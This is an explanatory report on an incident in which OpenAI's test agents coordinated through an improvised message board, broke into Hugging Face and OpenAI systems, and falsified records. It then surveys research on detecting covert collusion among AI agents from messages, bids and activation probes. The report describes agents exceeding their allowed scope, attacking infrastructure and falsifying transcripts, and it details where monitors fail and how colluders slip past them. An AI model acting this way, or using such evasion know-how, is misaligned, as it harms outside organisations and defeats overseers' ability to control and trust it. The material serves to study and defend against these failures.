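OpenAI's staff had found the earlier message board well before the attack. One team saw an agent using it in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the crash in early July, responders found signs of a break-in and repaired the store. The leaders in charge did not grasp how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the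 company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into its systems. It did not yet know that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. By then, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July this set off an alert about unusual account activity. OpenAI's investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July, 13 days after the main board began. It first disclosed the board on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026).

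OpenAI removed the package store from its research environment, stopped training the internal model and restricted access to its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. New training is meant to teach agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions.

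OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when responders let the test continue.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is a favourable test because the company used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring. OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

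### Limits of the outside inquiry

The outside investigators made three two-day visits to OpenAI. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones the investigators had already published, and OpenAI added the seventh. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

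The inquiry did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company responded, or how the behaviour arose in training. The public has only OpenAI's account of these matters. The inquiry also covered no events after 13 July, so it left out the agents' most serious attack on OpenAI's own systems.

The first 285 transcripts that OpenAI supplied contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The investigators pointed out that their material was incomplete, and OpenAI later provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They discovered that agents had successfully falsified records only after receiving this larger collection. To check the collection, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents in it. With a sample of that size, about 5% of messages could still have come from agents they never saw.

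Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately written a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

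Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but are not confident they would have caught one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The number of attackers, the share of falsified transcripts and the few cases in which agents considered reporting to humans all depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications. The message count is more reliable because it came from fixed text-matching rules.

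### Disagreement about its importance

Experts disagreed about the attack as soon as OpenAI announced it. One expert, Cools, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and that the AI had followed its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the attack showed the "highest level of autonomy" yet seen in hacking by language models.

OpenAI's later tests support Cools on the safeguards. The standard prompt and software of its public products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But the agents did not follow their prompt's instruction to use only the named flaw.

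An article in Lawfare, written before the full reports, criticised OpenAI for describing the failure as something other than negligence or a badly configured test. The technical report strengthens that criticism because it shows that OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding the break-in at its package store. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

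The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks talk of a "swarm" makes the events sound stranger than they were, and in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* he calls the actual explanation "relatively mundane". Nothing in the two reports requires a mysterious cause, since thousands of copies of similar models had similar problems and a place to leave notes. This is a reason to doubt the more dramatic descriptions, but not to expect such attacks to be rare, because many companies run large numbers of similar agents.

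OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", but also an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and misleading messages from peers. Agents improvise message boards more often than they escalate from sharing notes to attacking an outside company. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to create such boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have also created them.

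The choice of remedy depends on whether the main problem was the agents' motives, their environment or their influence on each other. Cotra told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will look for new gaps. Bariach and Harry Law argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) that well-behaved agents do not necessarily form a well-behaved group, so the rules and incentives between agents need as much attention as the agents themselves.

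The attack only partly supports that argument. Some agents overcame their doubts after hearing from peers, which suggests that the group made its members behave worse. But the individual agents were not well behaved to begin with. In May, one had used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. Comparing the same agents on the same impossible tasks, with and without a message board, would help separate the two explanations, but neither report includes such a comparison.

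## Detecting collusion from messages and actions

The operator of a marketplace where agents from several companies trade has much less evidence than OpenAI, which had its agents' messages and written reasoning on record. The operator can see what the agents write, which tools they call, when they act and what they choose, but each company keeps its agents' instructions and internal states private. Regret is of little use to the operator because measuring it requires knowing how well the group could have done. The remaining signals are votes, wording, timing, tool calls and statistical dependence between agents.

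### Votes and wording

In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, agents discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. A rule that flags any committee with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 for successful collusion. This result is almost circular, because collusion counted as successful only if every colluder voted that way. The rule also requires knowing which option the colluders want, and it cannot detect anything before the vote. In a second task, review boards decided whether to accept a flawed code change. Honest boards accepted some of these changes too, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the rule caught only 15% of the collusion.

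Before the vote, a monitor can examine only the discussion. The tests covered 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest committees. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a classifier based on word counts caught 20% of the attempts, and a small language model trained for the task caught 18%. Two larger models that read the discussion and judged each agent caught 10% and 25%. These rates were low partly because many colluders had not yet argued for their option in public.

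Wording is more useful for detecting collusion when agents don't try to hide it. Agents in Shi, Zhang and Yang's study discussed their collusion openly, and a word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 on episodes from that study.

### Normal separately, suspicious together

Suppose two agents bid in a series of auctions where the highest bid wins and the seller receives that amount. Each agent bids $100 half the time and $200 half the time, in no obvious order. Neither record looks unusual, but the seller's income depends on how the two records fit together:

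| How the bids are related | Auctions with a $200 bid | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 75% | $175 |
| Always the same | 50% | $150 |
| Always opposite | 100% | $200 |

If the agents always make the same bid, the seller loses $25 per auction on average. A monitor can detect this by counting how often their bids match. Two independent agents would match in about ten of 20 auctions, and the chance of 18 or more matches is about 1 in 5,000. That many matches is strong evidence against a pair the monitor already suspected. But 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, and about one of those pairs would match this often by luck.

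Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. If each bidder's own sequence of bids follows the same probabilities as under honest competition, a test that examines one bidder at a time flags colluders exactly as often as honest bidders, no matter how much data it uses. In simulations with eight bidders, two of them colluding, six single-bidder measures had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance level, while a test on pairs of bidders could detect the collusion every time.

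The proof assumes that whatever coordinates the bids changes independently from one auction to the next. If the same influence persists over several auctions, each bidder's sequence of bids becomes less random, and a monitor can detect this by testing a single bidder.

Matching bids also don't guarantee the colluders a profit. When outsiders are bidding, a pair that bids alike wins less often. Xu and colleagues found that the pair still gained in every case they checked where the outsiders' bids varied unpredictably, but it lost money against an outsider who always bid the same high amount.

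### Evidence from repeated runs

One matching pair of bids is not enough to show collusion, so these tests need many rounds. *Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) looks for hidden messages across repeated runs of the same group. According to Mohsin and Rahman, it combines several text-based tests into a sequential test, which accumulates evidence with each run. In the likelihood-ratio method described earlier, for instance, ten independent runs that each favour collusion by a factor of 1.6 together favour it by a factor of 110. That would pass an alarm threshold of 100, although no single run would look suspicious.

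This approach needs a group with stable membership, so it would suit a panel of agents that reviews documents every day better than the message board in the Hugging Face attack, where membership changed by the hour. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, a paper by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, raises two other objections: the agents in *Audit the Whisper* had no tools, and the colluders could change their code only within a fixed family of schemes.

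Ghanem proposes a detector for agents that do use tools and belong to different organisations. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- how much an agent's output reveals about an outcome, such as who wins an auction, over repeated runs
- whether the link between particular agents and outcomes is stronger than when the monitor shuffles their identities
- how far the wording departs from ordinary messages in the same setting
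- the timing and frequency of messages and actions
- the order of tool calls and the variety of their contents

Colluders who disguise their wording may still reveal themselves through timing or tool calls. A program combines the five signals into one score, and the alarm threshold is set using groups known to be honest.

That calibration matters more than the paper's theory implies. In theory, an honest agent's output reveals nothing about the outcome, but a supplier's bid helps determine who wins the contract. Honest agents are not interchangeable either, because a cheaper supplier wins more often. Both measures are therefore normally above zero even in honest groups, and the monitor has to learn by how much.

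The planned tests cover bidding for contracts, reviewing grant applications and reviewing code, with four to 16 agents, of which none, a quarter or half collude. The colluders need to pass only one to three bits per round, and they revise their signalling code up to eight times to lower the detector's score. Ghanem would compare the detector with a language model that reads the transcripts, *Audit the Whisper*'s test of dependence across runs, a regret measure, a detector of unusual interaction networks and a paraphrasing defence. Ghanem would also run a detector with access to the models' internal states to measure how much an outside monitor loses without that access.

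The paper does not show that its detector works, because its results tables contain "illustrative placeholders", which Ghanem says authors must replace with measurements before publication. Mohsin and Rahman nevertheless cite the paper as detecting covert collusion from behaviour alone.

The mathematical part does not depend on the missing results. It starts from the limit on how well any monitor can recognise hidden messages from text, then covers monitors that see only some of the messages. If the messages are independent, a monitor that sees a quarter of them has at most half the maximum advantage over guessing.

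### Dependence without an agreement

Honest models often make the same mistakes, as the voting studies showed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. The questions themselves may explain much of this overlap. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which examines copies of one model, the difficulty of each case accounts for most of the tendency to fail together.

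The dependence is much weaker in auctions, which have no correct answer that would lead honest bidders to similar bids. Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts. After controlling for everything the bidders knew about the items, they found an average correlation of 0.053 between bids from two agents based on the same model and 0.0001 between bids from agents based on different models. An auditor who knew only two of the six facts about each item would have measured 0.110 and 0.023, because bidders look coordinated when they respond to the same fact and the auditor doesn't know it.

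The same-model correlation disappeared when the researchers made the models' outputs more random. It was also too weak to see in a single pair, because chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.07 in either direction over the experiment's 200 auctions. Like the trading programs, the agents had made no agreement, but the seller could still lose money.

Real markets can contain far more dependence. Xu and colleagues also studied 77,684 bids from 39 bidding identities that compete to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A monitor would have to ignore correlations below a threshold somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81 to falsely flag no more than 5% of the pairs presumed honest. A longer record would not lower this threshold, because the correlations are real, not due to chance. The monitor would first flag five pairs with correlations of up to 0.992, but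 both bidders in each pair belonged to the same operator, which is legal.

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count independent decision-makers instead of looking for conspiracies. In one day's data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Counting this way would expose Sybil accounts, but it would still treat two operators who secretly cooperate as independent.

Colluders' actions can also be too weakly related for a test to detect. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, analyse a cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino that met every week from 1999 to 2005 to divide up contracts. They estimate that it raised prices by at least 45%. A standard test checks whether two firms' bids are still related after accounting for costs, such as distance to the site. It flagged only 17 of 103 pairs of firms, although all were colluding. The cartel's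 written rules favoured nearby firms with little other work, so its bids followed costs much as honest bids would.

Another standard test checks whether firms respond to costs in the same way. It flagged 33% of pairs during the cartel and 54% afterwards, when the firms were supposedly competing. The comparison is uncertain because the later period had only 40 contracts, but an investigator who relied on this test could have mistaken the later period for the cartel.

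### A significant result that was an error

A common way to test for dependence is to shuffle the agents' names and compare the shuffled records with the real one. If the pattern is much stronger in the real record, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) applied this test to the public records of DSEwiki, the German wiki that AI agents used as a message board. The test counted how many pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents.

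The first attempt appeared to find highly significant coordination only because the program had discarded pairs by the same agent before the test began. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, so the real record was certain to get the highest possible count, a result with a probability of about 0.0005 under the test's assumptions. Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of pairs from different agents was identical to the total number of pairs.

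After the correction, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%) came from different agents, which was significantly fewer than in the shuffled records. Agents often edited a page several times in a row, and shuffling the names broke up these sessions. The result was also sensitive to eight busy pages that almost every visitor edits, such as the front page. Including them would have increased the number of pairs to 556,513.

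Yet the agents were helping each other. A search for terms they used when passing on answers found 4,320 edits, or 32% of the total. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33 edits. The shuffling test missed this cooperation because it measured how closely in time different agents edited a page, which depended more on individual agents' habits than on cooperation.

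### Finding a partner in public

Most experimenters tell colluders who their partners are. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) studied how agents might find a partner when everyone can read their messages. They placed three, five or seven agents in a simulated company chat about a software project. Two had secret instructions to find any others with the same role, but did not know whether there were any. The rest had instructions to do their work and report suspicious behaviour.

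The agents talked for up to 15 rounds. Two of them could each privately name one partner, and they succeeded only if they named each other. The researchers ran 30 trials for each combination of model and group size, with and without advice on how to communicate discreetly.

| Model and condition | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no advice | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no advice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
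| GPT-5.1, no advice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with advice | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with advice | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1, with advice | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Claude's private notes suggest that without advice it often held back to avoid detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other agent to make the first move. Claude colluded successfully when given advice, so a low rate of spontaneous collusion does not prove that an agent is unable to collude.

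The ordinary colleagues never reported anyone. Nine monitors then reviewed the conversations. Each used one of three language models and read either one message at a time, one at a time with notes, or the whole conversation afterwards. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitors caught between 17% and 45% of the pairs that Gemini had formed without advice. A pair counted as caught if the monitor flagged either member, so a monitor that flagged 5% of agents at random would catch about 10% of pairs. Giving the monitors descriptions of how earlier pairs had communicated raised the range only to between 27% and 54%.

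The false-alarm rate applies to each ordinary agent separately. If the monitor's errors are independent, it would wrongly flag at least one agent in about 23% of conversations among five ordinary agents, which is probably too many for routine use.

Monitors sometimes leave a proposal unpunished even when they recognise it as an attempt to collude. In a separate game with a known partner, Kaushik and colleagues found that monitors recognised indirect proposals as attempts to collude in 81% to 99% of the cases examined. They still punished these less than direct proposals, and when they did not punish, they cited a possible innocent meaning. Forming a pair did no harm in itself, so these results concern preparation for collusion, and an operator would have to decide whether to act at that stage.

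### Choosing honest cases

Good teams also talk privately, make joint plans and avoid duplicating work. A detector's measured accuracy therefore depends on which honest behaviour the researchers compare with collusion:

| Study | Honest comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and Rahman | Committees with honest private talks, refusals to collude or open pressure, as well as ordinary ones | The researchers scripted the situations |
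| Kaushik and colleagues | Ordinary colleagues in the same chat | None was seeking a partner for an honest purpose |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Similar teams without a private channel | A private channel can also help honest teamwork |
| Ghanem | Groups with no incentive to collude | No measurements yet |
| Xu and colleagues | Pairs of bidders not known to share an operator | Some may share one, or collude |
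| Imhof and colleagues | The same firms after the cartel ended | Few contracts |
| Murtuza | The same edits with the names shuffled | Honest agents do not edit at random |

Mohsin and Rahman show how much the choice of comparison group matters. They used a classifier whose only inputs were the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee. The classifier distinguished colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but the AUROC fell to 0.54 when the comparison group was agents that had received the same order to collude and refused it.

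Human-style judgments have a similar problem. On the scale that Nakamura and colleagues gave their AI judge, a 1 means very weak hints of collusion and a 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". A team's rating can therefore rise from 1 to 2 through normal cooperation alone.

To set an alarm threshold, an operator needs honest cases from the system it runs, but past records may contain collusion that nobody noticed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 supposedly honest records involve collusion, and a good detector gives those 20 the highest scores. A threshold set to flag 1% of the records will flag only ten of the 20, and the alarm will miss future collusion that scores no higher than the other ten.

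## Detecting collusion from models' internal states

A company that runs all the agents on its own computers can look for collusion inside the models as well as in their messages. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called activations. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 5,120 numbers each. An agent that hides a plan still uses it to choose its words, so traces of the plan may appear in the activations even when the words seem innocent.

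Two collusion detectors published in 2026 use models' activations, and both had nearly perfect headline results. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman tested both detectors on agents that had refused an instruction to collude. Neither detector could reliably distinguish these agents from the colluders.

### How a probe scores an agent

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers collect messages from known colluders and known honest agents, and record the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each message. These activations depend on all the text up to that point, including the agent's instructions, the conversation and the message itself. The researchers rescale each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the messages. They then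 use logistic regression, a standard method, to find the weights that best separate the two sets of messages.

If z is the list of rescaled activations and d is the list of weights, scaled to length 1, the agent's score is

s = z · d = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.

If there were only two activations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations of 2 and 3 would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, and one with activations of −1 and 0.5 would score −0.2. Mohsin and Rahman rescale the scores so that a score of 3 is three standard deviations above the average for honest messages.

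Logistic regression will use any difference between the two sets. If the colluders in the training data all wrote longer messages, the probe could measure message length instead of collusion.

### How scores become a group alarm

The simplest way to judge a group is by its highest score, which Rose and colleagues call Peak Suspicion. Another of their methods, Deception Split, is designed for groups of four with two colluders. It subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

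For the usual case in which the number of colluders is unknown, Mohsin and Rahman adapted a scan statistic, a tool originally developed to find unusual clusters on a map. It considers every possible set of suspects C and calculates

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/c + 1/(n − c)),

where n is the number of agents and c is the number of suspects. The square root allows for the fact that averages of only a few scores vary more by chance. The set with the highest S(C) becomes the list of suspects, and its value becomes the group's risk score.

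Suppose five agents score 0.1, 3.0, 0.2, 2.6 and −0.1. There are 30 possible sets of one to four suspects, but for each size the best set always consists of the agents with the highest scores. The monitor therefore needs to check only four:

| Suspects | Average of suspects | Average of the rest | S(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent | 3.00 | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| Second and fourth | 2.80 | 0.07 | 2.99 |
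| Second, third and fourth | 1.93 | 0.00 | 2.12 |
| All but the fifth | 1.48 | −0.10 | 1.41 |

The second and fourth agents are the suspects, with a risk score of about 2.99. If honest scores were independent and normally distributed, a particular pair would reach this value in about one committee in 700. Because the monitor searches all 30 sets, up to about 4% of honest committees could reach it. Real scores may not follow that distribution, so Mohsin and Rahman set the alarm threshold from the results of honest committees.

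In tests, the scan identified colluders better than it detected collusion. With the best probe, it identified the colluders almost perfectly before the vote. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 76% of collusion attempts, while taking the highest score detected 86%.

### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues introduced a benchmark called NARCBench in April 2026 to test whether a probe trained in one setting works in others. It has three parts:

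- **Core** has 50 scenarios in which four agents choose between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. Each scenario runs once with honest agents and once with two colluders, who receive a motive and talk privately before three rounds of public discussion and a vote.
- **Transfer** has 72 runs of six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting.
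- **Stego** is the blackjack card-counting scheme, with 20 games that include colluders and 20 that do not.

The researchers trained probes only on Core, using 36 of the 50 collusion runs. They discarded runs in which the colluders did not coordinate or did not both vote for the assigned option.

They compared five ways of judging a group. Besides Peak Suspicion and Deception Split, these were the Asymmetry Probe, a classifier that uses the average and spread of the scores; Sorted Concatenation, a classifier that uses all the agents' activations in order of score; and Activation Alignment, which measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other. On Core, every model reached an AUROC of 1.00 with at least one method. The other two parts gave these results:

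| Model | Transfer, best method | Transfer, worst method | Blackjack, best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 (Deception Split) | 0.48 (Activation Alignment) | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 (Asymmetry Probe) | 0.73 (Activation Alignment) | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 (Asymmetry Probe) | 0.58 (Activation Alignment) | 1.00 and 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 (Activation Alignment) | 0.56 (Peak Suspicion) | 0.99 and 0.40 |

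The blackjack results are impressive because the probes were not trained on any card games and the colluders invented a new code for each game. But an operator would have to choose a method in advance, and Activation Alignment was the worst method on Transfer for three models and the best for the fourth. Rose and colleagues had expected no method to be best everywhere, because the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strongly collusion affects their activations.

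Language models that read only the table talk did worse unless they were shown what to look for. Claude Sonnet 5 initially flagged all 40 games. It made no mistakes when given examples of similar card-counting schemes, but it caught only 11 of the 20 colluding pairs when given examples from Core, which resembled the probes' training data.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method on Transfer caught 38% of the collusion. When Mohsin and Rahman pooled the tasks, the best method for each model caught only 17% to 23%, though these figures are based on at most 36 honest runs. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the best AUROC on Transfer was 0.64, although detection in blackjack remained almost perfect.

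### AcMAS

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, take a different approach with AcMAS, which needs no examples of bad behaviour to define what is normal. It averages the activations of agents in runs known to be honest, after scaling each list of activations h to length 1. This average, μ, represents normal behaviour. The distance of a new message from it is

δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ,

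and AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.12. The researchers did use labelled attacks to choose the threshold. The calculation takes about three milliseconds per response, or 0.2% of the time the model needs to write it.

AcMAS was tested on five datasets of attacks that plant misleading text in an agent's prompt, tool results or memory. The main measure was F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). When agents took turns in fixed rounds, AcMAS averaged 0.94, compared with 0.72 for the best rival, which analysed the network of messages. When agents acted at irregular times, the reported figures were 0.93 for AcMAS and 0.38 for the same rival, although the detailed results give the rival an average of 0.43.

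AcMAS had a recall of about 94% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If one agent in 100 were compromised, only about 16% of AcMAS's alarms would be correct.

The detector can also fail when the task changes. When Xu and colleagues defined normal behaviour from 100 runs of a quiz and then gave the agents tasks with tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. The false-alarm rate fell to 16% after they added 200 honest runs of the new task, and to 7% after 300. They say that starting afresh with only the new task would take just 50 to 100 runs.

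These experiments concern hijacking rather than collusion. In the memory attacks, the hijacked agents also had different instructions from the others, including an order to convince their colleagues. A detector could score highly by recognising those instructions.

### Adding agents that refuse

In NARCBench, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had received an instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark adds refusers, which receive the same secret instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence telling them that they have decided not to take part. The refusers declined in 681 of their 706 private replies.

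In another group, all the agents receive the instruction to collude but can decide for themselves whether to join; 1,802 joined and 560 refused.

The committees reuse the 50 Core scenarios, with agents based on Qwen3-14B. The paper reports 2,500 committee episodes, though the main comparison alone uses 2,900. Another 1,476 episodes come from the code-review boards. Every instruction has five wordings, and Mohsin and Rahman always tested probes on scenarios and wordings absent from their training data.

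### A vote reveals the answer

The first objection is that a probe applied after the vote may be using the votes themselves, because the activations depend on everything the agent has read and written. The rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990, but it detects nothing before the vote. Two language models that read the transcripts had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and only 0.67 before it.

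Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench's Core results have this flaw. Rose and colleagues are inconsistent about where the Core activations come from, giving the three rounds of discussion in one passage and the final recommendation in another. The objection clearly applies to part of Transfer, where the activations come from each agent's final response. In the code-review tasks, that response includes a vote.

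### The instruction or the decision

The second, more serious objection is that a probe may not distinguish colluders from agents that refuse to collude. Mohsin and Rahman used their own data to train a probe the way Rose and colleagues did, on colluders and ordinary honest agents. Its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers was 0.46, no better than guessing. Before the vote, it caught only 6% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

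They also rebuilt AcMAS's detection method, since its code was not available. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of agents with an honest reason to talk privately and 19% of ordinary agents. Flagging refusers is a smaller fault in a tool meant to find agents under attack, because an operator might want to know about an attack that failed. But flagging three-quarters of the honest coordinators would be a nuisance whatever the tool is for.

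An obvious remedy is to include refusers and other suspicious-looking honest agents in the training data. Mohsin and Rahman call a probe trained this way the hard-negative probe. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of attempts before the vote. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting the instruction without that sentence.

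To test this, they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and recalculated the activations for the same public messages. The hard-negative probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in the code reviews (to 0.75) and in committees based on two larger models, Qwen3-32B (to 0.77) and Mistral-Small-24B (to 0.80). The instruction therefore accounts for most of the probe's success, though part of the fall may come from giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input.

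Another comparison avoids that problem. Some agents were told to collude but did not make a private deal or vote for the colluders' option. The probe still flagged 59% of the committees with such agents, compared with 90% when colluders acted on the instruction.

To guard against this kind of error, Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the scenarios and gave all four agents an identical prompt for the final vote. However, the colluders' separate instructions remained in the context from which the model calculated its activations. The researchers also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, which failed, as it should. That result rules out some faults in the method but not this one, because neither half had received an instruction to collude. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot directly verify their assumption that the probes detect how an agent understands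 its role.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar fault in probes trained to detect malicious instructions in the documents and web pages an agent reads. In the usual test, a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the length of the texts had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Ordinary probes also flagged a median of 80% of otherwise identical conversations without the attack. Adding such conversations and harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced this to 17%.

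Better training data worked well there because the probe only had to detect whether a piece of text was present. In collusion, an agent may obey or refuse the same instruction, so even a probe that detects the instruction perfectly does not show what the agent decided.

### What colluders leave unsaid

The third objection is to comparing probes with monitors that read messages. In 57% of attempts in the committees and 52% in the code reviews, no colluder argued publicly for the group's option before the vote. Even a good text monitor could miss these attempts, because the public messages may contain little evidence of collusion.

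To estimate how much the public discussion reveals, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label the position that each message supported. In a sample of 60 messages, 97% of its labels matched the majority view of three people. They then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of collusion attempts, and none of those in which the colluders kept quiet. The hard-negative probe caught 77% of these quiet attempts, but it had access to the effects of the secret instruction.

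This classifier sets an upper limit only for text monitors that rely on the agents' stated positions, though Mohsin and Rahman treat it as a limit for all text monitors. Some of their other text monitors did better, presumably by using clues such as tone. All the text monitors were still far behind the probe, and reading the text better could not close a gap that comes from secret information.

Most of the quiet attempts failed. Colluders publicly argued for their option in 81% of the successful attempts, so an operator concerned only with bad decisions would lose less by relying on messages.

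### Evidence of a decision

The agents that could choose for themselves provide a way to look for the decision. Since all of them had the same instruction, a probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused cannot use its presence. This decision probe did better than the hard-negative probe wherever the instruction was no help:

| Comparison (AUROC) | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
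|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose to refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The activations therefore seem to contain some information about what an agent has decided, but turning it into a usable alarm is harder. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the decision probe caught 19% of collusion attempts, which rose to 45% after Mohsin and Rahman added several kinds of honest agents to its training data. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the retrained probe caught 24%. If one committee in 1,000 colluded, about 4% of the retrained probe's alarms would be correct at the 1% rate and about 19% at the 0.1% rate.

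Most of the probe's worst mistakes involved agents that had agreed to cooperate privately for honest reasons, so it partly detects agreement rather than collusion. Adding examples of agents that chose to collude did not help. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe's limits come from the signal in a model of this size and from the honest examples available for comparison.

### Goals trained into the weights

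An agent can also acquire a goal in training, which leaves no instruction to detect. Mohsin and Rahman trained one version of Qwen3-14B on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and another on the replies of honest agents that had coordinated privately. They then gave both versions and the original model the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. The first version voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, and the other two models never did.

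Although the hard-negative probe had been trained only on agents with explicit instructions, it separated the colluding version from the honest version with an AUROC of 0.995. The decision probe reached 0.928. On messages that colluding agents wrote before any of them had publicly argued for the option, the probes' AUROCs were 0.991 and 0.891, respectively.

The alarm thresholds from the main experiment did not carry over. At the threshold that had given 1% false alarms there, the hard-negative probe flagged every committee with the colluding version, but also 21% of those with the honest version and 28% of those with the original model. The decision probe had no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding committees. An operator would have to recalibrate the hard-negative probe on honest committees and accept that the decision probe misses most colluding ones.

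The probes may have detected a writing style that the model picked up from the colluders' replies, rather than a goal. When Mohsin and Rahman used only messages written before any colluder had argued for the option, even in private, the decision probe's AUROC fell to 0.67, with a confidence interval that reached 0.50. Only 133 messages from colluding agents met this condition.

A separate experiment suggests that the signal is involved in how agents collude. While agents instructed to collude were writing, the researchers removed the component of their activations that a probe measures. The agents' success rate fell from 41% to 26%, while removing a random component did not reduce it. Adding the component to agents that refused to collude did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman hypothesize that the probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, whether it came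 from an instruction or from training, but they have not tested this directly.

### A protocol for testing detectors

Mohsin and Rahman turned their checks into a protocol for testing any collusion detector, including those that read only text:

| Check | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score every attempt before the outcome is known | The detector uses the votes |
| Include agents that refuse the instruction to collude | It detects that an agent received the instruction |
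| Remove the instruction and score the messages again | It depends on the wording of the prompt |
| Compare agents that had the same prompt but made different choices | It detects the prompt rather than the choice |
| Try a classifier that knows only message length, speaking order and similar facts | The task is easy without the model's activations |
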